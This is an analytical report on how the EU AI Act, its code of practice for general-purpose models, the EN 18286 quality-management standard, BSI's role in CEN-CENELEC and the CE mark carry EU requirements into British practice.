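The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers meet the Act's duties on general-purpose AI models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed it that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that refuse must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way.

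The code's commitments concern models on the EU market and do not extend to British users, but in practice much of the benefit still reaches them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the code encourages developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to put safeguards in place before release, because they cannot easily monitor use afterwards. If a developer offers the same model in London and Paris, users in both cities benefit from those safeguards.

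Other benefits of the EU rules do not extend to Britain. Developers must give the Commission documents and incident reports, but the code gives British authorities no right to them. A developer can also change the filters or features around a model by country without retraining it. If it releases a model in Britain but not in the EU, the Act's duties on general-purpose models do not apply.

In at least one case, EU rules affected a model worldwide. In a Hugging Face discussion that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired the models partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act and partly to tidy up their range. Users in Britain lost official support for the models along with everyone else.

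Compliance is also uneven within the EU, and British users cannot benefit from a safeguard that developers have not adopted there. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, written before the Commission could impose fines, describes companies that had published only a paragraph or two and questions whether some signatories intend to keep their commitments.

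### Pressure on Parliament to align

If the leading developers follow EU rules everywhere, the British Parliament has less reason to write different ones. Writing for the Centre for European Reform, Zach Meyers argued that any British rules on general-purpose models must be compatible with the EU's. He wanted Britain to impose similar duties, such as safety testing and cybersecurity, but with a higher and clearer threshold so that they applied to only a handful of models. He also suggested that a company following the EU's technical standards should count as complying with British law. Meyers reasoned that if EU rules slow innovation, Britain does little further harm by adopting them, because developers will already have adjusted their models.

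His argument is strongest where British and EU rules would require the same work from developers. It is weaker where Britain wants its own powers, because a developer's compliance with EU law does not allow British officials to inspect its models or order further tests. Ministers are seeking those powers in the cyber security bill.

Companies that already comply with EU rules have an incentive to lobby for the same rules in Britain, as Bradford noted, but such lobbying rarely seems to determine whether a rule spreads. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case in which it had, when European companies subject to an environmental management scheme helped turn it into an international standard. The heads of Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company called for an American privacy law after the GDPR took effect, but it is hard to tell how much lobbying followed. A company can also make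 compliance easier by opposing any British rule that conflicts with the EU's, without asking Parliament to copy the Act.

Few other countries have copied the EU AI Act. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA in 2025, found that Peru had passed laws similar to the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when its parliament was prorogued, and Brazil's had lost some of its high-risk provisions under pressure from industry. South Korea borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but required no outside audit before sale and capped fines at about €21,000. Bologa attributes the weak response to the Act's complexity and upfront costs, and to the fact that it came before governments had agreed on an international approach.

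Norway is adopting the Act, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take on most single-market law. Switzerland, which like Britain is outside that area and trades heavily with the EU, has chosen targeted changes to its existing laws instead. Swiss authorities still want those changes to be compatible with EU rules so that Swiss companies do not lose business in the EU.

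## How European standards enter British practice

British companies can already buy one of the European standards written to support the AI Act. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of them to complete the whole process. BSI sells it as BS EN 18286:2026, and Estonia's standards body, EVS, sells it as EVS-EN 18286.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

In May 2023, before the Act was law, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI. It revised the request in June 2025 to match the Act's final text. The Commission lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

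JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join it through national bodies such as BSI. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). European Commission officials also attend. The Commission told a European Ombudsman inquiry that it had seven registered observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not draft or vote.

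A finished draft goes to public enquiry, during which national bodies gather comments at home, send them to the committee and vote. A formal vote on the final text normally follows. By October 2025 the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well enough at the enquiry, it could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition. A British company that finds a fault in such a draft may therefore have to wait until that edition for a correction.

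BSI published EN 18286 on 23 July 2026 and said in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard provided a presumption of conformity with the Act. That was premature, because the presumption starts only when the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

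If the London firm that sells CV-screening software follows a cited standard, the presumption puts the burden on an Irish regulator to prove that the firm has broken the law. But the presumption applies only to the duties that the standard covers. EN 18286 mainly covers Article 17, which requires a documented quality management system, so a firm can follow the standard fully and still sell an inaccurate product.

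The original text of the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in one section of the Act, Articles 8 to 15. Article 17, which EN 18286 covers, is in the next section, so a lawyer could argue that the standard gives a weaker presumption than its publishers suggest. In practice, a regulator would struggle to fault a firm for following a standard that the Commission had requested, reviewed and cited for this purpose.

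### How EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, which BSI also publishes. The Commission asked for a new standard because it considered the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality system the Act requires.

Two days before EN 18286 came out, three BSI specialists compared it with ISO/IEC 42001 in a webinar, *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026). They explained that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while an EN 18286 audit examines whether a provider's procedures keep each AI system compliant with the Act from design to retirement. The standards overlap heavily on leadership, planning, staff competence and record-keeping. EN 18286 adds a strategy for complying with the Act, tests that each system must pass during development,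 monitoring after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

The ISO vocabulary defines quality as meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties, whereas EN 18286 defines it as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. An employer might be happy with hiring software that quickly rejects hundreds of CVs, but under EN 18286 the provider also has to consider the applicants.

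The comparison also helps show how useful EN 18286 would be to a firm that the Act does not bind. Naderi and colleagues judged that, for providers whose systems are not high-risk, about 47% of the clauses could be audited as written and 37% needed reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, including those on compliance strategy and technical documentation, had no purpose without the legal duties behind them. The researchers concluded that such providers could use the standard as a management tool but could not claim regulatory conformity from it. A firm that sells hiring software only in Britain is in much the same position. It might find ISO/IEC 42001 a better fit, although a customer could still ask for the European standard.

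### The unfinished standards

EN 18286 is meant to work alongside other standards that cover the AI systems themselves. Naderi and colleagues list five drafts:

| Draft | Subject | Articles of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Data governance | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
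| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, then set themselves a target of late 2026. The European Parliament reported in October 2026 that every standard except EN 18286 was still in development. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because of the delay.

British firms can therefore buy a European standard on how to organise their compliance work, but the standards on how accurate a system must be and how a person should oversee it are not yet finished. The unfinished standards are the most likely to change what a British job applicant experiences.

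The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It instead points developers to the voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. As a result, standards have so far given Britain no route into the EU's rules for the most advanced models.

### What BSI can and cannot decide

BSI kept its place in the European standards system after Brexit. In June 2021 the members of CEN and CENELEC created a category of full membership for it, starting in January 2022, with the same rights in drafting committees as before. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC General Assemblies agreed new governance arrangements*, every member must commit, as a condition of membership, to adopt European standards identically and withdraw conflicting national standards. BSI therefore cannot keep a rival British standard, even if ministers or British companies would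 prefer one.

In return, BSI can send experts, comment on drafts and vote. BSI says its experts and those of other national bodies led the development of EN 18286, but it does not identify any clause that the British experts wrote or changed. It is still plausible that they had influence, because a committee that works by consensus depends heavily on the people who attend and draft.

BSI has less power when members disagree. Under *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), bodies from outside the European Economic Area (EEA), such as BSI, cannot block a standard that the European Commission requested if the EEA bodies support it. The EEA members of CEN and CENELEC are the national bodies of the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (2023), since July 2023 the two organisations have counted every such vote twice, once for all members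 and once for the EEA members alone.

Suppose BSI supports a draft on human oversight because small companies could follow it cheaply. It votes for the draft, as do the Swiss and Turkish bodies and many from the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Measures to comply with new EU Reg. 2022/2480 amending EU Reg. 1025/2012* (2023), a training presentation, sets out what would happen next:

1. The draft passes among all members but fails among the EEA members, so the voting system marks it "pending".
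2. JTC 21 has two weeks to discuss the disagreement and advise the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC.
3. The matter goes to the boards within another two weeks. BSI can still argue its case there.
4. If the boards cannot agree, their EEA members settle the matter by a weighted vote, in which larger countries count for more.

In the opposite case, where the full membership rejected a draft but the EEA members approved it, the draft would pass on the EEA vote alone, with no such procedure and however BSI had voted. The EEA members also make the final decision on whether to accept a request from the Commission and on the annex that links a standard's clauses to the law. BSI's best chance of changing a standard is therefore during drafting, when a good technical argument can persuade EEA members.

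It is less clear whether BSI would have to publish a standard that it had voted against and that passed only on EEA votes. The membership commitment, as CEN and CENELEC announced it, has no exception. Under their internal regulations, however, a standard that passed only on the separate EEA count has traditionally bound only the EEA members and any others that voted for it. The 2023 training treated the duty to adopt as dependent on the outcome of the vote, so this exception probably survives. Even if it does, BSI might publish the standard because British exporters would need it.

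The Commission now wants to replace the 2012 law behind this system. The proposal includes new transparency requirements and a role for common specifications, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, and it can already use them under the AI Act if standards are late or inadequate. BSI has no vote on them and is not committed to publishing them. If the Commission relied on them more, Britain would have less say in the Act's technical rules, but fewer of those rules would become British Standards.

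### The AI Standards Hub

The British government has tried to get more people involved in writing AI standards. In January 2022 it announced the AI Standards Hub, which opened that October. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, runs the hub with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The hub keeps a searchable database of AI standards, offers training, does research and brings together people from companies, government and civil society. In March 2025 it held an international summit in London.

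The hub has no vote in JTC 21. A Leeds start-up could learn from it that a draft on data governance is open for comment, but would have to send its comments through BSI. To help write the standard, the start-up would have to join BSI's AI committee and ask to be put forward as an expert, though BSI would still cast the British vote.

The hub may well have made British participants better informed, but it is hard to show that it has changed a standard, because an expert who learned about a draft through the hub would speak in JTC 21 as a member of the British delegation. In its announcement of EN 18286, BSI credits its own experts and does not mention the hub.

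### Secrecy in the drafting committee

Outsiders cannot easily check who influenced a standard, because JTC 21 does not publish its agendas, minutes or membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and it wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The group had already asked the Commission for the affiliations and one working group's minutes, but officials replied that they did not hold them.

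The campaigners had some support in case law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished standards. But the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court has not decided whether the public may also see the papers behind them.

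Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission held the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them and was working to involve more civil society groups. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

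The secrecy also matters in Britain. If BSI helps to write a standard that British employers later use, job applicants in Leeds cannot find out what the British delegates argued for or which companies those delegates worked for. Applicants can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but few are likely to know about the enquiry.

### What a British Standard requires

A British Standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. BSI's publication of BS EN 18286 did not bring any part of the AI Act into British law. A firm that sells only in Britain can legally ignore the standard, and no British regulator can fine it for failing to meet Article 17.

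The standard is most likely to spread through contracts. A Leeds employer could require BS EN 18286 when it buys hiring software, perhaps because its lawyers want a recognised benchmark or because its Dublin office already uses the standard. The London firm would then have to follow it in Britain or lose the sale. An insurer could set a similar condition. BSI has a commercial interest in encouraging this, since it sells the standard along with training and certification. But by BSI's own research, only 24% of business leaders have an AI governance programme in their organisation.

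Parliament can give a standard legal force too. British product law has its own version of the EU's presumption: ministers designate standards that manufacturers can use to show compliance. Without an AI law, a designated standard has no AI duties to support. If Parliament passed such a law, ministers could designate EN 18286 for some of its duties, choose ISO/IEC 42001 or leave regulators to write their own guidance. BSI's promise to withdraw conflicting standards binds only BSI, so Parliament could still set a stricter rule.

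### CE-marked products in Great Britain

EU requirements can also enter Britain through products. A manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that a product meets EU rules, and Great Britain accepts the mark for many goods. Regulations that took effect in October 2024 made that acceptance indefinite for 21 sets of product rules, including those on toys, machinery, lifts, radio equipment and protective equipment. Under separate arrangements, manufacturers can sell medical devices in Great Britain until June 2030 if the devices meet the EU's current device regulations, and the medicines regulator has proposed removing that time limit.

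From August 2028, some of these products will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements in the EU. The requirements will apply where AI is the product or a safety component of it, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Naderi and colleagues explain that the assessors will check these requirements as part of the existing procedure. The maker of a surgical robot that passes can then sell it to a hospital in Leeds with the same CE mark. The patient would benefit from the EU's checks even though the UK Parliament had not required them.

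This will not happen with every CE-marked product. The grace period exempts unchanged models that were on the EU market before August 2028. A manufacturer that sells only in Great Britain can use the British UKCA mark, which involves no assessment against the AI Act. The Act is not one of the EU laws on the British list, so British inspectors would enforce the rules on medical devices or lifts but probably could not act on a breach of the AI Act alone. A British hospital that buys the robot also does not take on the duties that the Act places on deployers.

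Machinery is a special case because the Omnibus changes moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission will instead write the corresponding requirements into machinery law, which Britain does recognise. If ministers keep recognising the EU's machinery rules as those rules change, a factory robot could enter Britain under a law that contains AI requirements. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers follow such changes or stop following them.

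Great Britain's recognition of the CE mark makes no difference to hiring software, because Great Britain requires no mark on it. The EU will require the CE mark on high-risk hiring software from December 2027, but the London firm can sell a Leeds employer a version with or without the mark.
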